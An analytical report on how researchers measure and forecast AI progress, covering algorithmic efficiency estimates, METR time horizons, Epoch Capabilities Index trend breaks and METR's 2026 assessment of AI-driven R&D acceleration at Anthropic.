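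Ho, Denain and colleagues see a bigger problem in the assumption that b stays the same as methods improve. If newer methods raise b, the gains depend on scale and no single yearly rate describes them. Testing this would require frontier models trained at very different scales, and there aren't enough of them.

### The much faster rate of catching up

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even higher estimate. Aaron Scher wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. He used models from 2023 to 2025 and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of several benchmarks. For each score on the index, he took the first model to reach it and each later model that did so with less training compute than any before. He then fitted a line to estimate how fast the required compute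 fell.

The median of these slopes was 16 times a year, and an average using weights Scher chose was about 60. After considering other research, he estimated 20 times a year overall, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

The result depends heavily on the performance level chosen. One level gave a slope of about 30,000 times a year because Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week after xAI's Grok 3, the first model to do so, with far less estimated compute. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) has the same weakness. It estimated that compute requirements halved every 7.7 months for image classifiers with 60% accuracy but every 0.67 months for those with 88%.

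Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the Rosetta Stone study, suspected that Grok 3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model explained MIRI's high estimates, since both probably used compute inefficiently. Scher reran the analysis without them. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44, so Shah withdrew that claim. He still thought the method overestimated catch-up progress, partly because developers may have trained later models more heavily for the benchmarks, but he agreed that a factor of 3 a year was too low.

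Catching up can be faster than progress at the frontier because a follower can learn from models that already exist. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger "teacher" model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. The 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher. A developer who wants to surpass the best existing model has no better model to imitate.

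The main estimates therefore count different things:

| Estimate | Compute saving per year | Range given | Measure of performance | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | About 3 times | 1.5–64 | Loss on standard texts, 2012–2023 | Better pretraining methods and data |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | About 6 times | 1–50 | One capability score from 38 benchmarks | Changes in the recipe of the most capable models, including some post-training, with known distilled models left out |
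| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | 2–200, around an overall view of 20 | An average of benchmarks, 2023–2025 | Any way of matching an existing capability with less training compute, including distillation |

All three could be right at once. Suppose a leading company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP. A year later, the company could use its improved methods to match that model from scratch with a third of the compute, while a rival that trains on the model's answers could match it with a twentieth. A government that wants to know how soon smaller groups could reproduce a dangerous capability needs the twentyfold reduction for catching up, while someone forecasting the next frontier model needs the threefold improvement in frontier methods, perhaps with an addition for post-training.

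Narrower definitions of algorithmic progress give lower estimates. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates a factor of about 1.6 a year when data and model size stay fixed. That estimate leaves out most of the benefit of better training data.

Estimates can also agree without measuring the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, lists three sources with halving times of 6 to 8 months. One is Ho's study of pretraining loss, and another is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The third starts from the price of using models and removes the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three measurements of one quantity would be.

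In his February 2026 essay, Ho guesses that efficiency improves about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. He admits that this is hard to reconcile with what developers changed. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so a tenfold yearly gain would make it about a million times as efficient, although the two architectures are not very different. He thinks better data and scale-dependent methods explain much of the gap, but he isn't sure this works quantitatively.

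### Shared abilities and practice for the test

Researchers also use released models to predict performance without dividing up past progress. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, proposed a way to do this without training a new series of models. They describe models by a few principal components, which are weighted combinations of benchmark scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. As Ho, Denain and colleagues summarise the results, a handful of these factors explain much of the variation, and within certain model families they rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

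factor = θ·ln C + ν

Each family has its own θ and ν, so one family may need much less compute than another to reach the same level. All families share the same relation between the factors and benchmark scores, so the method predicts the same score on a coding test for two models with the same factors, even if one needed ten times the compute. A researcher can therefore learn from many developers' models without assuming that they all used equally good methods.

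This helps most with families that already have several models. A new recipe has a new θ and ν, which a forecaster can't estimate until some of its models exist. The number of factors also matters. Ho, Denain and colleagues used one factor, and Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark but worse on a test that involves images. An analysis of nearly the same data found a second factor that distinguished models that are strong at coding but weaker at vision and mathematics, a pattern common among Claude models. If developers put more effort into coding, a capability score based mostly on coding benchmarks will rise faster than one based on a broader set.

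Changes in training data can distort these comparisons even when a benchmark's questions stay secret, because newer models may have been trained more on the kinds of tasks the benchmark tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*.

One study trained older and newer models further on the same task-relevant data before evaluating them. Newer models had outperformed older ones with similar pretraining compute, but this advantage largely disappeared after the shared training. Much of the apparent improvement in compute efficiency on those tests therefore came from better preparation for the tasks.

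Practice can produce a useful skill, so it isn't necessarily cheating. If a company wants a model to fix software bugs, a model that has practised fixing bugs is better for the purpose. But an estimate of general efficiency includes this gain as if it carried over to tasks that developers haven't trained for, and it may not.

Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for this problem by comparing benchmarks on which major developers publish scores with those on which they don't. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the published benchmarks. With their average b, that corresponds to about a doubling of training compute, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The test also can't detect practice that helps on both groups. Training on many coding problems, for instance, could improve a model's score on an obscure coding benchmark almost as much as on a famous one.

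### Better training or longer reasoning

Newer models also use more inference compute, which the estimates of training efficiency mostly leave out. When a model had several scores on a benchmark, Ho, Denain and colleagues kept the highest. On their scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 scores 1.97, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning scores 2.22. With a b of 0.168, the difference is equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 4.4. Some of the improvement comes from new training and some from the extra reasoning, which users pay for each time they run the model.

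Toby Ord argued in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) that longer reasoning accounts for most of the gain from reasoning models. He separates the improvement at the old answer length from the further improvement when the new model reasons for longer. If he is right, part of the recent trend came from spending more on each answer. Users might accept a tenfold increase in cost once or twice, but developers can't repeat it indefinitely.

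One objection is that the split depends on the order of the steps. Consider an invented example:

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 55% |
| New model | 55% | 75% |

If we change the model first and then lengthen the reasoning, we attribute 5 of the 25 points to training and 20 to inference. If we lengthen the reasoning first, we attribute 5 to inference and 20 to training. Most of the gain comes from the combination, because reinforcement learning teaches the model to use a long chain of reasoning. Ord uses the first order, which correctly shows what the new model would lose if it had to answer briefly, but not that a developer could have got the same gain by letting the old model think for longer.

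Real comparisons are also less tidy than this table because a new release may have a different base model, post-training and evaluation setup, and companies seldom say which of these changed. Even the improvement at the old answer length can include gains from better pretraining data or a better harness. Epoch AI's estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain has the opposite weakness, because it expresses the whole improvement as a saving in training compute.

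In one example from MIRI's data, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B in reasoning mode outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven months earlier, with roughly an eleventh of the training compute. But it produced about seven times as many tokens on the tests, and Scher estimated that it cost more to run. He doesn't think the extra cost matters much for dangerous uses, since a single task usually costs little compared with what a malicious group could spend. Shah replied that costs do matter for the hardest tasks that models can usefully do today.

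Another reply to Ord is that the cost of reaching a given capability soon falls. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling by a factor of 13 each year. If that applied to reasoning models, an answer that needed $13 of computation this year would need about $1 next year, and long reasoning would soon be affordable for ordinary work. This weakens the claim that the gains will stay expensive, but it doesn't explain where they came from. If each new record requires longer reasoning than the last, the frontier still depends on rising inference budgets, even if matching last year's performance has become much cheaper.

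To find out how much progress depends on growing inference budgets, a developer could take base models from two successive generations and apply the older and the newer post-training to separate copies of each, with the same amount of compute for reinforcement learning. It would then test all four versions with the same tools at several fixed inference budgets. The budgets should be in FLOP per task, because a larger model uses more compute to generate each token.

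If the newer versions kept most of their lead when every model had the older generation's inference budget, progress could continue without models reasoning for longer and longer. If the lead mostly disappeared at that budget, and the older model with the new post-training caught up when it reasoned for longer, Ord's account would be closer to the truth. A forecaster who expected inference budgets to level off should then expect slower progress, even if training compute kept growing as fast as before.

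## Fitting one trend to capability scores over time

Because past progress is hard to divide among its inputs, some forecasters plot the capability of the best models against release date, fit one line and extend it. They need only the total yearly gain, b·k + g in the earlier equation, which they assume will continue.

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure that forecasters extend this way. Its trend is an exponential:

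h(t) = h₀·2^(t/T)

Here h₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the time since then and T is the doubling time. On a logarithmic scale the curve is a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes it steeper.

The strongest argument for this approach is that a total can follow a regular trend even when its causes change, as chip density did through successive S-curves. METR's series begins in 2019 with GPT-2, which did little more than continue a text, and runs through models that developers trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning (RL). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, for models from early 2019 to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which speeds up until it becomes infinite on a particular date. A forecaster could have extended the trend in 2022 without knowing that developers would turn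 to RL. METR also found similar exponential trends outside software, though the horizons themselves differed.

Many measurement errors also have little effect on the estimated growth rate. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it often comes from a few successful attempts and ignores the failed ones. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons changed more. Accounting for failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

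An error that grows with task length would change the estimated doubling time, much as the errors in small models changed the slope of Kaplan's scaling law. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would cause such an error. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short, METR would have underestimated the newest models most, and the true trend would be steeper.

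### The choice of fitting window

In January 2026, METR published a table of doubling times for three starting dates. The last column below applies each doubling time for two years, starting from the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025. These projections are simple arithmetic, not METR forecasts.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Horizon two years after Opus 4.5 |
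|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | about 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | about 255 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | about 1,600 hours |

The forecasts for late 2027 range from less than two 40-hour weeks of work to 40 weeks, a factor of 23 across the three windows. The choice of window matters more here than statistical error. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which gives 124 to 604 hours after two years, a factor of about five.

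The shortest window gives the fastest growth partly because it starts after a flat stretch. In METR's table, GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes in its March 2023 version and 3.6 minutes in its November 2023 version. GPT-4o, from May 2024, has a horizon of about 5 minutes. The horizon then doubled six times in 18 months, reaching 320 minutes with Opus 4.5. Forecasters should include a flat stretch in the fit if they think such stretches are a normal part of progress, and leave it out if they think RL permanently changed the pace. Choosing a window therefore involves judging what caused the trend.

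The result also depends on which tasks METR uses. The January table used a new task suite, which METR had enlarged from 170 tasks to 228. On the new suite, the two GPT-4 estimates fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. These changes alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 from 109 to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 barely changed, but METR kept its old estimates for pre-2023 models, so the early part of that line could not change.

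On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values in a fit. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If it lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20%, the 1,600-hour forecast falls to about 1,300 hours, and any given horizon arrives a month later on the fastest trend and two months later on the slowest. The correction should also lengthen the recent doubling times a little, because it affected recent models most.

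### The break in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on many more kinds of test than METR's suite. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two straight lines, joined at a break, to the best ECI scores up to December 2025. The break fell in April 2024, after which the best score grew about 90% faster than before, at around 15 points a year. This implies an earlier rate of a little under 8 points a year. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to September 2026, put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

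The later figure is more convincing evidence because the 2026 scores stayed close to the steeper line and could not have influenced the break date, which Epoch had already chosen. A better fit to past data is weaker evidence, since two lines always fit at least as well as one, and an analyst who searches for the best break date can find an apparent change in ordinary noise.

The ECI also makes it less likely that the acceleration in METR's results comes from peculiarities of METR's tasks. But it isn't fully independent evidence, because both measures cover many of the same models and include a lot of coding, which developers have worked hard to improve.

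The break in the trend comes slightly too early to fit the usual explanation, that reasoning models trained with large-scale RL caused the acceleration. Epoch places the turn to large-scale RL around September 2024, five months after the break. Only a few models set a new record each year, so the true date of the break could easily be some months later. Alternatively, something else, such as better training data, may have started the acceleration before reasoning models arrived.

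### A one-time lift or a lasting change

One explanation of the acceleration is that RL was catching up with pretraining. While RL used only a small share of training compute, developers could increase its compute tenfold every four months, the pace Epoch cites. Once RL takes up a large share, its compute can grow only about as fast as total training compute, or roughly fivefold a year. Its growth then falls from 3 factors of ten a year to 0.7. If each factor of ten in RL compute adds the same amount of capability, RL's yearly contribution falls by more than three-quarters. Khatri's S-shaped curves suggest that each factor of ten may also add less than the last.

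On this account, the trend steepens temporarily and then returns to its old slope. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 3.5 months instead of every seven for two years, which makes it about 11 times as long as it would have been. If seven-month doubling then resumes, the horizon stays two years ahead of the old trend. A forecaster who extrapolated the faster rate would be right about the current level but would overestimate later ones by a growing margin.

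Alternatively, progress may have moved to a faster trend that will last. RL may have given developers a way to keep finding improvements, such as building better training tasks or applying RL to stronger base models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks that part of the recent speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for example because of RL, rather than from greater research effort. If so, the same effort now produces more progress, and will keep doing so unless the easier gains run out. AI systems that help with research could speed up progress further.

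Forecasters who favoured a one-time lift expected a slowdown to begin during 2026 and to be complete in 2027, so only the first part of their prediction has been tested. The clearest comparison is on the ECI, where GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. If the best score had kept rising by 15 points a year until January 2026 and by 8 points a year after that, it would have reached about 161 in September 2026. At 15 points a year throughout, it would have reached about 166. Epoch scored GPT-6 Astra, released that month, at 167.

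METR's time horizons also fit the faster trend better, though less clearly. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours. Extrapolated from Opus 4.5's horizon, the slower trend (since 2019) gave about 7 hours for that date and the faster trend (since 2024) about 9. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. For that date, the slower trend gave 9.5 hours and the faster one 19.

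These results show that overall progress did not slow when predicted, but the boost from RL may still have faded. The evidence for this is OpenAI's record of its pretraining losses, which thezvi summarises in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except in the larger GPT-4.5. It began improving again with GPT-5.3, and the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 is very large. On thezvi's reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning, and pretraining has since become an important source of gains again.

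If that is right, a forecaster could have correctly predicted that RL's contribution would shrink and still have been wrong about the total, because a different input began contributing more at about the same time. Defenders of extrapolating the total have this kind of case in mind. But it is a single case, and the loss record has problems. OpenAI acknowledges that it used a small amount of held-out text, Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is a measurement artefact, and the graph may not correct for GPT-4o's change of tokenizer.

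Another possibility is that the trend jumped once more in 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone who looks only at public models can argue that capability jumped at Mythos and the pace otherwise stayed the same. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models, which METR has since examined, rule this out. But Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026) that Mythos was not far off the ECI trend. A jump that appears on one measure but barely on a broader one may reflect a gain in software skills or an artifact of METR's hardest tasks.

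### Curves that flatten

Forecasters who expect a slowdown can fit a curve that flattens. In early 2026, a team at the Wharton School fitted several curves to METR's data and concluded that the trend would probably flatten. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts that the next model released performed better than the team had predicted. The essay compares this to the United Nations repeatedly projecting that falling birth rates in some countries were about to level off.

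METR had declined to fit a flattening curve to its own data, because small differences in the early part of such a curve can lead to wildly different ceilings. The mathematics shows why. Let x be the horizon on a purely exponential path and L the ceiling. A logistic curve with the same early growth is

h = x / (1 + x/L)

When x is a tenth of the ceiling, h is only 9% below the exponential, but when x equals the ceiling, h is half of x. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, about a factor of two either side of its 320-minute estimate. We therefore couldn't tell from that measurement alone whether the model was on an endless exponential or already halfway to the ceiling.

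A series of models is more informative, because the growth rate on a logistic curve falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At half the ceiling, a doubling time that started at 89 days has risen to 177. But a forecaster needs several good measurements spread over half a year or more to detect this slowdown, and a little noise in the last one or two can create a false bend or hide a real one. The Wharton team was extrapolating from a stretch of data like this.

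The missed prediction is evidence against flattening in early 2026. It is much weaker evidence about 2028, because a logistic curve with a higher ceiling would have fitted the next few models as well as the exponential did. A reason to expect a particular ceiling has to come from outside the curve, such as from the supply of chips or useful training tasks.

### When models solve the longest tasks

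The newest points on METR's chart have the most influence on a short-window fit, and they are also the least certain. METR estimates a horizon by fitting the chance of success, p, to the human time for a task, m:

p = 1 / (1 + (m/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. For Opus 4.5 on the old suite, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Those figures imply a shallow curve, with β about 0.58. If success on tasks of length h rose from 50% to 55%, the horizon would grow by about 40%.

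METR needs many tasks on both sides of the 50% point to place it accurately. The January suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. When a model solves most of the long tasks, the results give little evidence of where its success rate would fall to 50%, so METR has to infer that point from the fitted curve.

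This had become a serious problem by Opus 4.6. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for the model's 12-hour horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", and Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the preceding months was real. When METR added Mythos in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so its chart is poor evidence for or against a forecast of 1,600 hours.

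Marcus replied that the tasks had run out only at a 50% success rate, and that there was still plenty of room at 80% or 95%. He is right, and the 80% horizon is closer to what a user needs when mistakes have serious consequences. METR says that its trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, but individual models can depart from this pattern. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, while its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as that of older models.

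Performance is also harder to measure at higher success thresholds. METR says that at 99% it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Broken tasks also affect the 80% threshold, but less so, because a fifth of attempts may fail and failures caused by broken tasks count toward that fifth.

### Work that is hard to check

METR's tasks are also unlike most work. An algorithm can score all of them, which limits how open-ended they can be. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists other differences that METR has acknowledged. No task involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few carry a severe penalty for a mistake. Witkin concludes that the chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He also objects that the human completion times came from a small, unrepresentative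 group of people.

METR's own description supports a narrower reading of the chart. By METR's definition, a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer about two hours, and someone familiar with the project would need less time. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that they do much worse when people judge the whole result than when an algorithm does. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

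Forecasts for messy work depend on whether this gap is constant. If models were always ten times worse at messy work, the trend for that work would have the same slope but reach each level later. But RL works best on tasks that an algorithm can score, so the shift to RL could have raised METR's horizons faster than performance on other work. In that case, part of the acceleration since 2024 would not carry over to that work.

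*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, addressed both problems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that needs judgement.

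In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. There was still some progress on evaluation design, where METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

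That is an improvement, but two verbal ratings aren't enough to tell whether progress is exponential or how it compares with progress in coding. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. A forecaster who wants to extrapolate progress in judgement therefore has to use the slope of the coding trend, without knowing whether it applies.

### Comparing the trend with companies' own work

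Researchers can also check whether benchmark trends carry over by looking at the work AI companies give their own models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed OpenAI researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

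In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technologist and author Naam (2026) compared OpenAI's data and similar data from Google with the horizons that forecasters infer from benchmarks, all at 80% success. For matched models, the inferred horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, the ratios were 111 and 114. He also estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the whole frontier on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

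The 26.7-hour horizon is an estimate converted from an ECI score. METR's measurements become unreliable at 16 hours, so forecasters have to estimate longer horizons this way. They take models that have both an ECI score and a METR horizon, relate the score to the logarithm of the horizon, and extend the relation to newer models. Because adding ECI points multiplies the horizon, small errors grow quickly.

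A rough conversion from ECI scores to time horizons, based on two models, shows how sensitive the result is to its inputs. OpenAI's o1 has an ECI score of 142.3 and a horizon of about 40 minutes. GPT-5 has a score of 150 and, in METR's January table, a horizon of 214 minutes. On these figures, each ECI point lengthens the horizon by about 24%, and GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 converts to about 145 hours at 50% success. With Lee's rounder figure of 3 hours for GPT-5, the result is about 83 hours, so shortening GPT-5's horizon by about a sixth lowers the estimate for Astra by more than 40%. A serious conversion would use many more models, but it would still extrapolate far beyond the data.

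Naam's comparison therefore combines uncertainty about the conversion with a real difference between benchmarks and company work. METR's warnings gave reason to expect that difference. OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would put company work 15 months behind the benchmark at METR's fastest rate and almost three years behind at its slowest. A lag that long would matter a great deal for planning, but the trend would still be exponential.

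Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict. If that holds generally, the benchmark trend is too steep for real work, and a forecast based on it becomes less accurate every month.

The choice of 80% has a large effect on this result. OpenAI's success rates for the two lengths of task allow a rough check, if we assume that success falls with task length as it does in METR's formula and place each group at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale:

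| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| Horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The time horizon hardly changes at an 80% success rate, as Naam says, but at 50% it doubles about every five months, a rate between METR's trends since 2019 and since 2023. The 50% figures are more trustworthy because they lie in or near the range of task lengths behind the calculation, while the 80% figures require extrapolating down to tasks of about 15 minutes. Both sets of figures rest on four rounded percentages, and OpenAI's researchers may have given agents harder work as the agents improved. Still, the same data can suggest either near-stagnation or fairly fast exponential growth, depending on the success rate the forecaster picks.

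One of the three objections Naam responds to is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. It covers much more than research and coding, so two models with the same score may differ a lot in how well they do the work that OpenAI and Google need.

Another objection is that some company tasks may be impossible for any agent, perhaps because they depend on information or permissions it doesn't have. If 15% of tasks were impossible (an invented figure), an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. With a success curve as shallow as the one in OpenAI's October data, that alone would shorten the 80% horizon about eightfold. METR's horizons should be less affected, because METR removes or repairs tasks it finds faulty. The objection explains a growing gap only if impossible tasks have become more common or better agents now run into them more often.

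The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case figures from OpenAI and Google understate what the best models can do. This would affect the 33-fold and 41-fold ratios less than the comparison with the whole frontier, because the ratios match each company's data to the models it used. To test the objection directly, Naam would need equally detailed figures from Anthropic, which has not released them. When METR assessed Anthropic's research from the inside in October 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

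## What METR found with access to Anthropic's internal data

Anthropic has much of the information that outside forecasters lack, including the compute used in each stage of training and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. In 2026 it let METR study these records from inside the company, with access that METR calls unprecedented. The resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is therefore a good test of whether private data can show why progress has sped up.

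METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November. It took no payment, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. The data METR lists, as quoted by thezvi, include benchmark scores, training compute in each area, the efficiency of pretraining and RL over time, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with staff. It neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), so it relied on the company's records of how they performed.

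Some of the main findings are measurements and others are judgements:

| Question | METR's answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster have benchmark scores risen since October 2025? | 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5–2.8) | Measurement: a trend fitted to Anthropic's scores |
| How much faster are the models improving on well-specified tasks? | About twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 | Judgement from benchmarks, interviews and redacted evidence |
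| Did faster growth in training compute cause the acceleration? | No, and METR is confident of this | Inference from Anthropic's compute records |
| How much of the acceleration is due to AI assistance? | Perhaps 80% | Judgement, which METR calls substantially uncertain |

Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure for these tasks were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. That range describes the staff's uncertainty and isn't a confidence interval. Most but not all of the team agreed on the central figure.

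### The benchmark trend

The 1.9 figure comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI. Anthropic calculates it partly from internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. By this measure, Anthropic made about as much progress in the year to October 2026 as in the two years before.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. As Brinsa points out, it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of models and from the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. That assumption matters because if the hardest tasks are further apart in difficulty, solving them counts for more, and the newest models gain most. METR's alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

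The estimated acceleration also depends on where the break in the trend is placed. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it fitted the trend with breaks at different models. With a break at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With a break at Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of more than four. The segment after that later break was almost entirely a single jump, which Todd thought at the time might be a fluke (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*).

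METR could check this with newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased ones, which finished training between July and October 2026. METR dated released and unreleased models alike by when most Anthropic employees got access to them. Dating released models by their later public launch would have made the recent trend look steeper than it was.

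Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, its published report on that model's tests, reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR explains that its own figure, 1.9, is higher because it added the newer models. If the acceleration were a one-time jump, adding later models would tend to lower the estimate. Suppose progress had continued at 15 points a year, apart from a single jump of 8 points in spring 2026. The gain in the first year after the jump would be 23 points, about 1.5 times the old pace, but the gain over two years would be 38 points, only 1.3 times the old pace. The estimate rose instead, which favours a lasting change, although the rise is small compared with the interval around the estimate.

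It is less clear that the whole industry accelerated. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the change. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which may have distorted the combined trend. Epoch's public index also shows no second acceleration up to September 2026, but it covers only models that outsiders can test, and a company other than Anthropic often has the best score.

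METR also warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later acceleration look larger. For example, if Anthropic's scores rose by 15 points a year in that period when 20 would have been normal, a later rate of 28.5 points a year would be 1.9 times the actual baseline but only about 1.4 times the normal one.

The AECI relies on tasks that are easy to check, which could make the acceleration look larger than it is. Naam's data from OpenAI and Google also suggest slower progress on companies' own work. But METR says that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

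### Compute, hiring and AI assistance

METR's access to private data was most useful for studying training compute. Outsiders can only estimate how much compute Anthropic used, but METR could see whether its growth had sped up. METR concluded that faster compute growth, one of the simplest explanations for the acceleration, was not the cause.

If compute kept growing as before, everything else must have improved much faster, by an amount that depends on the old split between the two. Suppose the total doubled from 15 points a year to 30 while compute's contribution stayed the same. The contribution from everything else would then have risen sixfold in world A from the earlier example, from 3 points to 18, and about 2.4 times in world B, from 11 to 26. METR had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising because research tends to have diminishing returns and to depend on growing compute,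 so the other inputs would have to grow by a remarkable amount to double the total.

A chip shortage could still slow AI progress, even if faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration. AI agents that help with research use inference compute, and researchers need chips for experiments.

METR found it much harder to divide the improvement in everything else among its causes. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI help they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. METR guesses a share of about 80% for October 2026, but thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

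The collinearity problem also arises within a single company. AI use grew over the same months as other inputs changed, so even exact records of each can't be used to estimate what would have happened without AI. Comparing teams might help if some adopted AI earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their progress. But if a team adopted AI early because its work was easy to automate, the comparison would overstate how useful AI is to other teams.

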